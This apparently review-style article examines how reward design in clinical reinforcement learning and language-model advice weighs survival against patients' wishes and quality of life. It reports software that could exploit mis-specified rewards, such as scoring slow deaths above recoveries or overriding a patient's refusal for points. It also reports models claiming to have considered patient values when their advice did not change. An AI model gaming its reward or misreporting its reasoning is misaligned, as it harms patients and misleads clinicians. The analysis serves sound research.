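They defended the reward by saying that 90-day survival "is what matters to patients". This is a sound reason to prefer survival to a blood-pressure target. Earlier trials had found that improving short-term measurements could make long-term survival worse, and experienced doctors warn juniors against treating the numbers instead of the patient. But it is an incomplete description of what patients want, since only about a quarter of the former intensive-care patients and relatives in the interviews described earlier put survival above everything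 else.

### Errors in timing

The four-hour steps caused a less obvious problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at half past eight, doctors start a vasopressor at nine, and the pressure is normal by ten. The summary for eight o'clock to noon may show a normal average pressure and a high vasopressor dose, as Jeter and colleagues warned. Software could learn from this that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors.

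The same summary mixes up cause and effect. It describes the patient's state partly with measurements taken after the treatment began, so the software learns to choose a dose from information that the dose has already changed. In actual use, it would have to choose the dose at eight, before any of those measurements had been taken.

*Off by a beat* (Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) examines such errors. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites the study when listing problems that researchers face in reusing clinical records. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports that most studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis have used the same four-hour set-up, so the error could affect many results.

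Shorter steps would help with some of this, but doctors don't work to a fixed timetable, and may make three decisions in ten minutes and then none for six hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on regular steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. Standard evaluation on old records could not detect this weakness if the records had been divided into the same regular steps. A hospital could therefore start a trial based on results that would not hold on a real ward.

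Newer software has also recommended too little treatment for very sick patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) tested how models changed their recommended vasopressor dose when a patient's condition changed. One model lowered the dose as lactate rose, although guidelines call for more support. The researchers link this to cases in which doctors stopped vasopressors to begin comfort care. The records had no label to distinguish these patients from those who had recovered. The usual measure of accuracy, which compares the model's doses with the doctors' doses, did not detect the problem. A model can match doctors' doses closely on average and still recommend the wrong doses for the sickest patients.

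### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The most prominent recent policy covers a narrower decision than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. If it isn't enough, doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials have given little guidance on when to do so. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained software to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, in a study called *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS).

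The policy was trained on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested on 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to start the drug earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when doctors' decisions matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They were also less likely to need dialysis, but no less likely to need a ventilator.

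The reward combined survival with several signs of improvement. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website for intensive-care doctors, sets out the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower organ-failure score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure back to the recommended minimum within four hours | +1 |
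| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

As The Bottom Line points out, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, and so does one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, who earns 44 points and loses 20 for dying. With the discount of 0.99 an hour, and leaving aside the points for improvement, the patient who dies scores higher, at about 22.8 compared with 21.4 for the one who recovers.

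A patient who remains in shock for the study's full 120 hours and then dies scores about 64 on the same basis, three times the score of the patient who went to the ward after a day. Points for improvement could narrow the gap, and the software could not delay anyone's discharge, since it only chose when to start one drug. But the same scoring would reward a system with more control over treatment for long stays over quick recoveries, a result that might resemble the thirty-day problem in surgery.

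Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABC’S of AI* that small rewards for better measurements can add up over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death, and that the original researchers had not calibrated these values against any evidence. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a penalty for death so large that the smaller rewards could never exceed it.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave each part of the reward equal weight, the link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour time steps, or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

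Murray and colleagues also think the benefit is larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was about 5% lower with the drug, but the results were also consistent with no effect. About 41 of every 100 patients died in the hospitals used to test OVISS. A 5% reduction would lower that to about 39, while the odds ratio of 0.81, if it applied to the whole hospital stay, would lower it to about 36.

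The larger benefit might come from choosing the right moment for each patient, which the trials did not do. Some analyses of earlier studies suggest that vasopressin works better in less severe shock. But unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the benefit. The records did not show where the infection was or how soon doctors had controlled its source. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues, a missing factor could account for the whole result if it was linked to both following the policy and surviving, and changed the likelihood of each by about 46%. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

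The Bottom Line adds that the training method could select actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, with no penalty. The same weakness led to the minimal treatment of the sickest patients, although here the policy leaned towards more treatment.

The study also had no information on how well survivors could think or look after themselves.

### No randomised trial yet

Only a randomised trial could show whether following one of these policies saves lives. When the AI Clinician appeared, its developers planned to try it in British hospitals, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Their later study of its safety, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and used them to identify when a recommendation would be unsafe. Such checks can catch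 a dangerous dose without relying on survival estimates.

Eight years on, there is no known randomised trial of the AI Clinician. The real-time bedside study mentioned earlier is a pilot meant to prepare for one. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* gives a target of 64 participants in four intensive care units and lists the pilot as not yet recruiting, though the listing may be out of date. The pilot is observational and tests whether the system can work on a ward, so it cannot show an effect on survival.

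OVISS has not been tested prospectively either. Its researchers say it would need randomised trials before bedside use, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

A trial called VASSPR is testing whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, without using the software. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how hospitals, in random order, encourage doctors to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is either low (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) or four times higher. The OVISS policy typically started it at 0.2, and doctors at 0.37. If the lower threshold saves lives, the case for starting early will be much stronger, but the trial will not show whether the software can pick the right hour for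 a particular patient.

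## Tests of rewards that count more than survival

The OVISS reward already counted more than survival, but its extra points could give a higher total to a patient who died slowly than to one who recovered quickly. Other researchers have added different goals to survival, or replaced it, and compared the results. Because they all worked from old records, they could study how a reward changes the software's recommendations and how those recommendations relate to past outcomes, but not whether patients would do better.

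### Days off the ventilator

Ventilators can injure the lungs, and the risks of infection and muscle wasting grow as treatment goes on. But survival also depends heavily on the patient's underlying disease, so the death rate is a poor guide to how well doctors set the ventilator. Several large trials have instead counted ventilator-free days, the days in roughly the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator.

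Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, built a reward on this measure. Their software chooses six ventilator settings every hour, and they trained and tested it on the records of 12,572 patients from American and European hospitals. The reward for each hour is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{measurement } i \text{ in safe range}]}{\sum_i w_i} \;-\; 1 \;+\; w\,\frac{\text{ventilator-free days}}{D}$$

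where $D$ is the length of the period, usually 28 or 30 days. The first part is the share of seven measurements that are in a safe range. Blood acidity and four measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide count twice as much as blood pressure and heart rate. Subtracting a point every hour discourages the software from prolonging ventilation to collect points for safe measurements.

The researchers compared this with a reward of plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, with and without the points for safe ranges. They then checked how closely the software's estimates of future reward tracked two things doctors care about.

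| Reward | Correlation with measurements in safe ranges | Correlation with time on the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days and safe ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Survival | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Survival and safe ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

Adding safe ranges to the survival reward made almost no difference, because the 200-point difference between survival and death far outweighed an hourly gain of at most one point. The new reward solved that problem but did not achieve its main purpose, which was to strengthen the link with shorter ventilation. Software rewarded for safe measurements should assign them higher values, so a correlation of 0.37 is weak evidence that patients would benefit.

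Ventilator-free days also depend on how researchers count deaths. Some give zero to anyone who dies within the period. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between coming off the ventilator and dying, to distinguish patients who come off it before death from those who die on it. By this count, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 of a 28-day period and dies on day 15 has ten ventilator-free days, two more than a patient who needs the ventilator for 20 days and survives.

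Giving the reward every hour could also encourage long stays on the ventilator. The researchers argue that it does not, because the amount shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the limit, but it shrinks slowly. With $w = 1$, $D = 28$ and their discount of 0.99 an hour, two days on the ventilator add about 36 points from this part of the reward and 14 days add about 48. The hourly deduction counters this, but whether it is enough depends on $w$ and on how many measurements are in range.

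All three learning methods scored better than the doctors on the new reward. The highest-scoring policy also chose the settings least like those in the records, and estimates are least reliable for such settings. Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians were more likely to adopt the policy that stayed closest to existing practice, although it had the smallest estimated gain. They planned a study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

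### Survival as a check on the reward

*medR* takes survival out of the reward and uses it to help choose between rewards. A language model writes several candidates, each with the form

$$R = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

where $\Phi$ scores the patient's physical condition, $C$ is the cost of the treatment and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Because the reward depends on the change in $\Phi$, the software earns almost nothing for holding a patient steady. The researchers wanted to prevent a failure they attribute to rewards that simply add points for stability to points for survival, which is that software can collect the stability points while the patient gets no better. The cost term means that if two treatments have the same effect, the less intensive one scores higher. It measures intensity, however, and not how the patient experiences the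 treatment.

To choose among the candidates, the researchers checked how well each one tracked patients' outcomes. They scored each outcome as one point for survival plus the share of the stay during which organ failure remained close to its starting level. A survivor therefore scores at least 1 and a patient who dies scores at most 1, so a death can never score higher than a survival. Two further checks covered how recent the measurements were and how much improvement each dose produced.

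They then trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857), and compared them with policies trained on a reward of plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death. Higher scores are better.

| | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Policy trained on survival | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Policy trained on the *medR* reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

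For dialysis, the two policies are indistinguishable, since both have 95% confidence intervals of about −52 to −17. For sepsis, a much simpler reward based only on organ failure scored −13.1, almost as well as *medR*, so the sepsis result is less decisive than it looks.

The scores are hard to interpret. To compare policies with different goals, the researchers used a single reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and estimated each policy's score by importance sampling. The policy trained on survival was therefore scored on a goal it had not been trained for, so its low score does not mean that more patients would die under it.

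### Learning from discharge summaries

Anyone who writes a reward by hand has to give every goal a weight. Pace (2025), in *Predictions, Policies, Rewards*, lists survival, quality-adjusted life years and the prevention of particular complications as possible goals in healthcare, and proposes learning the reward from human feedback instead. Such feedback is expensive to collect. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* looks for it in the summaries that doctors already write when a patient leaves the hospital or dies.

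The researchers had a language model read the summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 to 5. They paired patients with different grades and trained a reward to predict which of the two had done better. If $R_i$ is the total reward over patient $i$'s stay, the basic model gives the probability that $i$ did better than $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

A two-point lead, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Training gave more weight to pairs with widely different grades and to summaries that described sepsis treatment in detail.

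The team trained treatment policies on 25,370 intensive-care stays in Boston, using this reward and several others. They then compared patients' outcomes by how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity at the start. For each standard deviation of extra distance, the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high under both the new policy and the survival policy. Distance from the new policy was more strongly linked to poorer recovery. Patients had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer for the survival policy, and their shock lasted 7.8 hours longer, compared with 5.1. Among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the gap between the policies in support-free days was smaller (0.59 fewer days against 0.52), and the confidence intervals overlapped.

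Part of this advantage may come from the same illusion that produced the AI Clinician's U-shaped graphs, because the new policy favoured lighter treatment than the survival policy did. Adjusting for severity at the start cannot account for what doctors learned later in the stay.

The grades also raise the question of whose values the reward contains. The researchers wrote this scale into the language model's instructions:

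| Grade | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sudden or early death, possibly with something that doctors could have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with a very poor outcome |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Every survivor ranks above every patient who died. Grade 3 includes catastrophic, irreversible brain damage and permanent dependence on a ventilator, so the scale ranks survival in that state above death even for patients who would rather have died. The instructions also point towards grade 3 for patients who leave for hospice care, or with a do-not-resuscitate order and a plan not to escalate treatment. Someone who chose to go home and die in comfort may get the same grade as someone who survived in the condition she most feared. Of the two grades for death, the one for a long decline ranks higher, although many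 people would prefer a quick death.

Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries to check the model. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, giving exactly the same grade in 72% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the model applied the scale as doctors would. No patients or relatives took part, so there is no evidence that they would accept the scale. Zhao points out that learning a reward from preferences or language does not remove the value judgement. In this study, the researchers made that judgement when they ranked the five grades.

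### A reward for less pain

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* gives a reason not to respond to these difficulties by rewarding comfort instead of survival. As described earlier, agreement with a policy trained only to reduce pain was associated with more deaths, while agreement with one trained to reduce both pain and death was associated with fewer.

Leaving aside the discount, the second policy's reward over a whole stay is

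$$R = -\bar{p} - 10\,d$$

where $\bar{p}$ is average reported pain as a share of the maximum, and $d$ is 1 if the patient died in the hospital or within 30 days of leaving, and 0 otherwise. The pain-only policy had no second term.

The two policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy tended towards more opioids and less propofol, a sedative. The joint policy shifted towards fewer opioids and more propofol, an approach the researchers consider closer to guidelines for frail patients. Counting survival also did not seem to make patients less comfortable. Closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with less reported pain, and this association was stronger than for the pain-only policy.

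The researchers call these findings preliminary. Doctors also give opioids to dying patients for comfort after they stop trying to prolong life, so patient records would link opioids with death even if the drugs had shortened nobody's life. Still, a reward for low pain scores is the same whether a comfortable patient is recovering or dying. That difference matters a great deal for most patients, so removing survival from the reward does not solve the problem of giving it too much weight.

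With a weight of 10 on death, maximum pain throughout the stay lowers the reward by one point, as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. A firefighter who would go through intensive care again for a 1% chance of survival would want a higher weight on death, and other patients would want a lower one. The researchers deliberately required death to count for more than pain, but they list the exact ratio among the technical settings that they tuned by how well the networks' predictions fitted the data. That fit does not measure how much pain a patient would accept for a better chance of living.

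### Fourteen rewards for stroke

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) made the broadest comparison. The main analysis used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, and the software chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent further clots. Rhee tried 14 rewards and five families of learning methods, but did not test every reward with every family.

Most of the rewards used the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). In the standard version, the final reward after three months was

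$$R = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3\,[\text{died}] + 0.1\,[\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A patient without symptoms scores 0.1, a bedridden patient who needs constant care scores −0.83, and a patient who dies scores −1.3. Unlike a simple survival reward, this one makes a large distinction between good and bad survival.

With this reward, the software appeared to do slightly better than doctors. But a patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. If patients with mild strokes usually receive a certain prescription, the software can credit the drugs with a recovery that was likely anyway. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A patient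 who was expected to reach step 4 but reaches step 3 gets a higher reward than a patient who was expected to reach step 1 and does so. Under the standard reward, the second patient would score far higher.

| Outcome in the reward | Apparent gain over doctors | Gain after subtracting the expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| The same, with a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours | +0.0101 | +0.0025 |
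| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | −0.0004 |

None of the gains in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. One step on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even the largest apparent gain was only about 8% of a step. The gain of 0.0101 would still have looked convincing, with a p-value of 0.0002. It had also passed a standard test for bias from unrecorded differences between patients. That test could not detect this error, because stroke severity was in the records and had entered through the reward.

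Rhee also tried a reward that weighted each level of disability by its estimated value to patients, and another that combined several goals. Neither produced a gain distinguishable from zero, even without the correction for severity.

The correction may have removed some real benefit, which Rhee estimates at no more than 27%. Even allowing for that, the gain would be less than 3% of a step. These hospitals also had little room to improve, because they already followed guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were receiving the recommended type of drug. The study therefore does not rule out larger gains from richer rewards where practice varies more.

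It does give a reason to doubt apparent gains from any reward based on outcomes. The discharge-summary reward has the same weakness, since a patient who arrived only mildly ill is likely to earn a 5 whatever the doctors did. Survival rewards have it too, so choosing a better outcome to measure does not make it easier to tell what caused that outcome.

### Weighted sums, separate results and hard limits

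Most of these rewards are weighted sums, which are convenient because the software needs a single number to maximise. But the weights determine how much of one goal can be traded for another. Zhao argues that if small changes in the weights produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with how its goal was specified and has not found a best policy.

Another option is to report each goal separately. In the earlier example, treatment A saved 40 of every 100 patients but sent only 10 home, while treatment B saved 35 and sent them all home. Suppose treatment C saves 34 and sends 30 home. B beats C on both counts, so C can be dropped. Choosing between A and B requires a judgement about what survival without going home is worth. The remaining options form a Pareto frontier, which Zhao considers more informative than a single score when people disagree about the trade-off. It is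 less helpful when a doctor needs one recommendation. *medR* uses a frontier to compare candidate rewards, but then settles the trade-off by formula, automatically picking the reward closest to an ideal score on all three checks.

Some things should not be part of a trade-off at all. Zhao argues that a firm clinical exclusion should not be written only as a large negative reward, because the software can trade it away. Take an invented patient who has clearly refused a ventilator. The software earns 100 points if she lives, loses 100 if she dies and loses 50 for recommending a ventilator against her wishes. Her chance of survival is 60% with the ventilator and 30% without it:

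$$\text{Ventilate:}\quad 100(0.60) - 100(0.40) - 50 = -30$$

$$\text{Respect her refusal:}\quad 100(0.30) - 100(0.70) = -40$$

The software recommends the ventilator despite her refusal. With a penalty of 50 for overriding her, it will do this whenever the ventilator raises her chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points. The language model trained to treat sepsis, described earlier, has a similar threshold for breaking guidelines. It loses 10 points for a breach, and survival scores 30 points more than death. If nothing else changes, a breach therefore increases its expected score when it seems to raise the chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points.

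A penalty above 200 would protect the patient in this example, because no change in her chance of survival could be worth more than that. In a real system, the designer would have to know the largest total the other rewards could reach, which is difficult when points accumulate by the hour. A very large penalty can also outweigh the remaining goals, as the survival reward outweighed safe ranges in the ventilation study.

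A hard limit removes forbidden options before the software compares scores. Yousuf and colleagues did this in one version of their system, cutting 26,880 possible combinations of ventilator settings to the 1,870 that doctors had used. Rhee blocked all prescriptions that broke clinical guidelines, which would otherwise have made up about 6% of the software's choices. Limits on an average are weaker, because a rule that no more than 1% of recommendations may override a refusal would still allow ten in every 1,000. This is why Zhao thinks rare but severe violations may need a limit on each action.

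Hard limits can fail if the rules behind them are poor. Yousuf and colleagues point out that an unsafe combination stays available if some doctor once used it. A limit based on a patient's refusal could instead block too much. If "no ventilator" on her form referred to permanent unconsciousness, she could die of a treatable pneumonia because the limit blocked the recommendation to ventilate her. Such a limit therefore suits refusals that are clear, current and meant for the situation she is in.

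### Where the patient's wishes would have to go

None of the rewards in these five studies includes what the individual patient wanted. At the end of the scoring period, the woman with the brain injury might still be unconscious and on a ventilator, or she might have died on it after a long decline. Three of these rewards, and the survival reward described at the start, would score those two outcomes as follows.

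| Reward | Alive, unconscious and ventilated | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at 28 days | 50 | −50 |
| Ventilator-free days over 28 days | 0 | 0 |
| Grade from the discharge summary | 3 | 2 |
| Standard stroke reward | −0.83 | −1.3 |

These figures leave out the smaller points for vital signs and organ function. Ventilator-free days come closest to her son's view, but only because they treat the two outcomes as equal. They would also treat them as equal for Helga Wanglie, whose husband thought the difference mattered more than anything else.

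Changing the weights for each patient would not be enough, because the sepsis software's description of a patient does not include their wishes. It consists of 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The software must give the same recommendation to two patients who match on all of them, even if they want different things. For the software to treat them differently, a designer would have to add their wishes to the description as well as to the reward.

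## Written-case experiments on how doctors and AI models weigh survival

Software can also learn from the choices doctors say they would make, without any reward based on the patient's outcome. Researchers give doctors written cases, vary the details and estimate how much each detail affects the decision. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, did this for decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Unlike the sepsis software, their system includes the patient's wishes in its description of the patient.

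### The Amsterdam choice experiment

Intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals helped choose twelve criteria that they thought influenced decisions about whether to continue treatment. After a pilot, the researchers invited 75 doctors to the main experiment. The 36 who completed it were 26 specialists and ten fellows in intensive care medicine. Each doctor considered 25 invented patients and chose whether to continue each patient's treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

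The cases were forms listing the criteria. They gave the patient's age, frailty and life expectancy before admission, whether the patient was deteriorating or merely not improving, how much the patient was suffering, and how much longer intensive care would probably last. They also listed the expected lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestion. The last item was whether the patient or family would find the expected physical disabilities "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable". No form named a disease, and the criteria did not include the chance of survival.

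The researchers fitted a multinomial logistic regression to the 900 choices. This model gives continuing a score $V_C$ and the one-week trial a score $V_T$, and fixes the score for withdrawal at zero. The probability that a doctor would continue is then

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{e^{V_C}}{e^{V_C} + e^{V_T} + 1}$$

The formula for the trial has $e^{V_T}$ in the numerator instead of $e^{V_C}$, and the formula for withdrawal has 1. Each score is a constant plus a contribution from every criterion. A criterion's coefficient is how much the score changes when that criterion moves up one level, for example from age 55 to age 70. If the coefficient is negative, moving up a level makes withdrawal more likely.

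### One patient with different wishes

A 70-year-old patient is not improving and will probably need another couple of weeks in intensive care. Before admission, the patient was mildly frail (3–4 on the frailty scale) and had a life expectancy of one to five years. The patient's suffering is limited. The doctors expect mild heart failure (class II of four on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung damage and slight to moderate neurological disability (2–3 on the modified Rankin Scale), but no kidney damage or need for tube feeding. The patient might find these disabilities acceptable.

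| | Continue | One-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.28 | 3.55 |
| Not improving, but not deteriorating | +1.25 | +0.28 |
| Age 70, two levels above 40 | −3.70 | −1.94 |
| Frailty 3–4 | −1.08 | −0.32 |
| Prior life expectancy of 1–5 years | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Mild heart failure | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Moderate lung damage | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Slight to moderate neurological disability | −0.70 | −0.26 |
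| Total (added before rounding) | 1.36 | 1.04 |

Since $e^{1.36} \approx 3.89$ and $e^{1.04} \approx 2.82$, the probability of continuing is $3.89/(3.89 + 2.82 + 1)$, or about 50%. The probability is 37% for the trial and 13% for withdrawal.

If the same patient would most likely find the disabilities unacceptable, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 and the score for the trial by 1.94. The model then gives 9% for continuing, 26% for the trial and 64% for withdrawal. The odds of continuing rather than withdrawing fall by a factor of about 27, because $e^{3.28} \approx 27$.

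These percentages are less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the patient's wishes on continuing treatment runs from −4.17 to −2.39. The model typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor had chosen, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options, though Thoral and colleagues describe its fit as good. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among the doctors. For example, fellows gave frailty much more weight than specialists did.

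### What colleagues would do

The researchers built the model into a website. A doctor fills in the form and sees what percentage of colleagues would make each choice, with colours showing how strongly each criterion favours continuing or withdrawing treatment. A doctor about to withdraw treatment from the first version of this patient would see that only about one colleague in eight would do the same, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

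The model was fitted to doctors' choices, and the study did not test whether those choices were good for patients, so disagreement with the model is not evidence that a doctor is wrong. Thoral and colleagues warn that the system could reinforce majority opinions, which is partly why they show percentages instead of advice. They also cite similar experiments in which members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, and recommend testing the model with the public and patients' associations. Dutch law allows doctors to withdraw treatment they consider futile, so doctors elsewhere might answer differently.

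Suppose the woman who fell down the stairs was fit before the fall and has a healthy heart, lungs and kidneys, but is not improving and will need tube feeding. Her neurological disability falls into the form's worst category, and her son has told the doctors that she would not accept it. The model estimates that 44% of doctors would continue treatment, 24% would try another week and 31% would withdraw it. However, that category doesn't distinguish people who cannot walk without help from people who are permanently unconscious. Doctors who knew that she would probably never recognise her children might well be readier to stop.

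### The weight on age

Age had the largest influence of any criterion. The table shows the model's percentages for the patient in the worked example at each of the four ages tested.

| Age | Disability possibly acceptable: continue / trial / withdraw | Disability most likely unacceptable: continue / trial / withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88 / 11 / 1 | 61 / 29 / 10 |
| 55 | 75 / 22 / 3 | 31 / 36 / 33 |
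| 70 | 50 / 37 / 13 | 9 / 26 / 64 |
| 85 | 23 / 40 / 37 | 2 / 13 / 85 |

By these estimates, doctors would be more likely to withdraw treatment from an 85-year-old who might accept the disabilities than from a 40-year-old who probably would not. Being 15 years older lowers the score for continuing treatment by 1.85, more than the 1.40 drop for having the worst category of neurological disability instead of little or none.

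The comparison across ages depends partly on the model's assumption that a patient's wishes change the scores by the same amount at every age. The model also assumes that each 15-year step in age has the same effect, although the researchers found signs that the effect was uneven.

Frailty, prior life expectancy and expected organ damage have their own coefficients, so the weight on age is additional to theirs. Thoral and colleagues suggest that frailty may matter more when doctors decide whom to admit, and age when they decide how long to continue treatment. Doctors may also have used age to estimate the chance of survival, which the forms did not give. Or they may have thought that a younger patient had more to lose, since the highest category for life expectancy was "more than five years".

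Age is a defensible rough guide to survival when nothing better is available, but a hospital with a good forecast would no longer need it. A doctor who has already allowed for the patient's age and then defers to the model's percentages would count age twice. The belief that the young have a stronger claim to treatment is a moral view, and an 85-year-old who wants to live could reasonably dispute it. The colours on the website at least show that age is being given weight, whereas a policy learned from hospital records could give it the same weight without anyone noticing.

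### Language models and doctors on the same dilemmas

Few experiments have tested language models' treatment advice in end-of-life cases, so it is still unclear whether that advice favours prolonging life or comfort. Sim and colleagues used resuscitation scenarios, but their agent's task was to predict what each participant wanted, so its answers do not show how a model would weigh survival outside that task.

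The closest test is ValuePrism, a set of 50 medical dilemmas. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave it to 12 language models and 25 American doctors. The cases cover critical care, palliative care and several other fields, and each requires a choice between two defensible options. One concerns a girl born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with severe disability, and her parents want all treatment to continue. The options are to insert a new line and continue treatment, or to take out the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

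Chandak and colleagues labelled each option by whether it promoted or violated each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then used a logistic model, similar to the Amsterdam one, to estimate the relative weight each decision-maker gave to each principle. The published results do not show how often the models chose to prolong life.

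The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. All 12 models gave it less, from 6.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 31.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The priorities of four models, including GPT-5.2, were further from the group's than those of 95% of the individual doctors.

Giving little weight to autonomy is different from favouring survival. A model that does so is more likely to recommend comfort care against the wishes of the baby's parents, but also a ventilator for a patient who has refused one. It could therefore make either of the two errors that the injured woman's doctors face. The researchers have published the models' answers, so others could sort the end-of-life cases by whether the recommended option prolonged life.

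The exact weights are uncertain. When eight doctors relabelled the options, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the ranking of the models by how much they differed from the doctors changed little. The 25 doctors were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and may not represent the profession.

A sturdier finding is that each model nearly always gives the same answer when given the same case again. When the researchers put each case to a model ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about 82% of cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the doctors, but the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided doctors most. Their explanations usually included principles on both sides, so a family could read a balanced discussion without learning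 that many doctors would have recommended the opposite.

### How wording changes a model's advice

Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences that described what was at stake. When the new wording kept the meaning, three newer or current models departed from their usual answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original case. When the new wording reversed the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, the rate rose to 23%, so the models were responding to more than wording. But in most trials the advice stayed the same after the reversal, even though the designers had tried to write cases that depended on values rather than medical facts.

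*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested the conflict between length and quality of life more directly. Four models advised on two patients, one having chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort, and rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale of 1 to 5. In some versions the patient said quality of life mattered more than length, and in others that living longer came first. Further versions varied the patient's attitude to risk, cost and other matters.

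When the patient's preference was not stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect how much treatment its software recommends for a patient who has not said what she wants.

Statements about length and quality of life moved the ratings by about 1.1 points on average. The evidence of a shift was strong when patients put longevity first and weaker when they put quality of life first. The p-value in the second case was 0.002, which missed the study's corrected threshold of about 0.001, although Basu lists the result as significant. The models may respond more readily to a wish for more treatment, but two of them started only one point above the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to recommend less.

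Across all the preferences tested, ratings shifted by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but it is 13% to 27% on the study's own index. Every response included a statement that the model had taken the patient's values into account, even when the rating did not move in the expected direction. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive to them.

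This was a small pilot, and neither patient was deciding about life support. The models also rated their own recommendations, so a change from 4 to 3 might not reflect any real difference in treatment.

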